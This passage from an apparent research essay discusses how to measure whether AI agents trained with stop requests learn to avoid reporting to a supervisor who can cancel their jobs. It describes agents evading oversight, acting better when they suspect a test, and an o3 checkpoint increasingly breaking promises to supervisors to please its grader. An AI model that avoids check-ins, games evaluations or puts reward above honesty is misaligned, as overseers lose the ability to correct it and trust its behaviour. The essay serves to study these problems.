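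An experiment that uses a single wording might measure only how agents respond to that wording. Both groups should see the same instructions in several wordings, including some that did not appear in training. Renaming the reporting tool is another check, similar to moving the stop in a gridworld. If agents trained with stops avoid a tool called "report progress" but readily use one called "status update" that reaches the same supervisor, they have probably learned to avoid the first tool's name.

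A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated. How much this awareness changes behaviour is unclear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a model that researchers had trained to act differently in tests. It also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. If agents that were trained with stops reported more reliably when they suspected a test, the visit difference would understate their avoidance in ordinary use.

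One advantage of measuring visits is that the test can end before any stop request appears. *ShutdownMod* asked two other language models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from a test. For SWE-chat, the average estimate rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the transcript included the stop request. An experimenter could cut real developer sessions just before a long job and record only whether the agent reports or starts the job. This would work less well with the two benchmarks, where the estimates were already above 0.9 before the request. The model under test may also notice different clues from the models that made these estimates.

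### The cost of repeated training

Cullen and colleagues trained each of their small language models in 5 to 9 hours on a single graphics card. Training two groups of 20 such models would take 8 to 15 days, which is manageable. But their models gave only one answer of at most 50 tokens per episode, while one coding agent in *Automata from Agent Traces* took an average of 87 steps per run. With 87 answers of that length per episode, the same 40 training runs would take about two to three and a half years on the same card, and larger models would take longer.

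Researchers can run these episodes with less time and computation. A program can return a prepared result at once instead of running the two-hour test in the example. Episodes can also start from recorded histories that stop at the decision state, so that the model writes only a few steps, but this will miss agents that avoid reporting by splitting up the job before they reach that state.

Stable training settings reduce the number of runs needed. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate chosen for a smaller model. The share of claims it answered with "not enough information" varied by about 14 percentage points between runs. At a quarter of that learning rate, the variation fell to 1 point. They chose the new rate using only the baseline group, so the choice could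 not favour the methods they were testing.

### Comparing checkpoints of one run

Developers of large models may be able to afford only one full training run, but they usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages. If a run includes stops, an experimenter can compare how often an early checkpoint and a late one report before a long job. This comparison has the same weakness as the before-and-after baseline, because the model learns many other things between the two checkpoints.

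Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show how controls can make such a comparison more convincing. They studied whether OpenAI's o3 model came to follow the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They took four checkpoints from one run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty. For others, the documents said the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy broke a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a task:

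| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A late checkpoint might respond more strongly to the grader simply because it learns better from documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests of coding style, some of which set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European Union law. The models' response to the grader grew during training, while their response in these other pairings changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents would have raised both.

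A test for avoidance could use a second kind of check-in as a control. Suppose that between two checkpoints, reports to a supervisor who can cancel the job fall from 90 to 50 per cent of tasks, while notes in a log that nobody reads until the end fall from 90 to 80 per cent. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves a drop of 30 percentage points that a general decline in reporting doesn't explain. This calculation assumes that both kinds of check-in would have declined equally without cancellations.

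That assumption could fail if a model recognises tests more often as training proceeds. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that during part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. If reporting to a supervisor looks like an alignment test and writing in a log does not, a late checkpoint might report more often for that reason alone, which would hide avoidance.

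Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint for their coding-style tests, 144 in total. All of the copies descend from one original run, so they can't show how often another original run would turn out the same way.

With saved checkpoints, researchers can also copy a model just before its first stop and continue training some copies with stops and some without, which takes less compute than training each one from scratch. If the stops come in the last tenth of training, each copy needs about a tenth of the compute of a full run.
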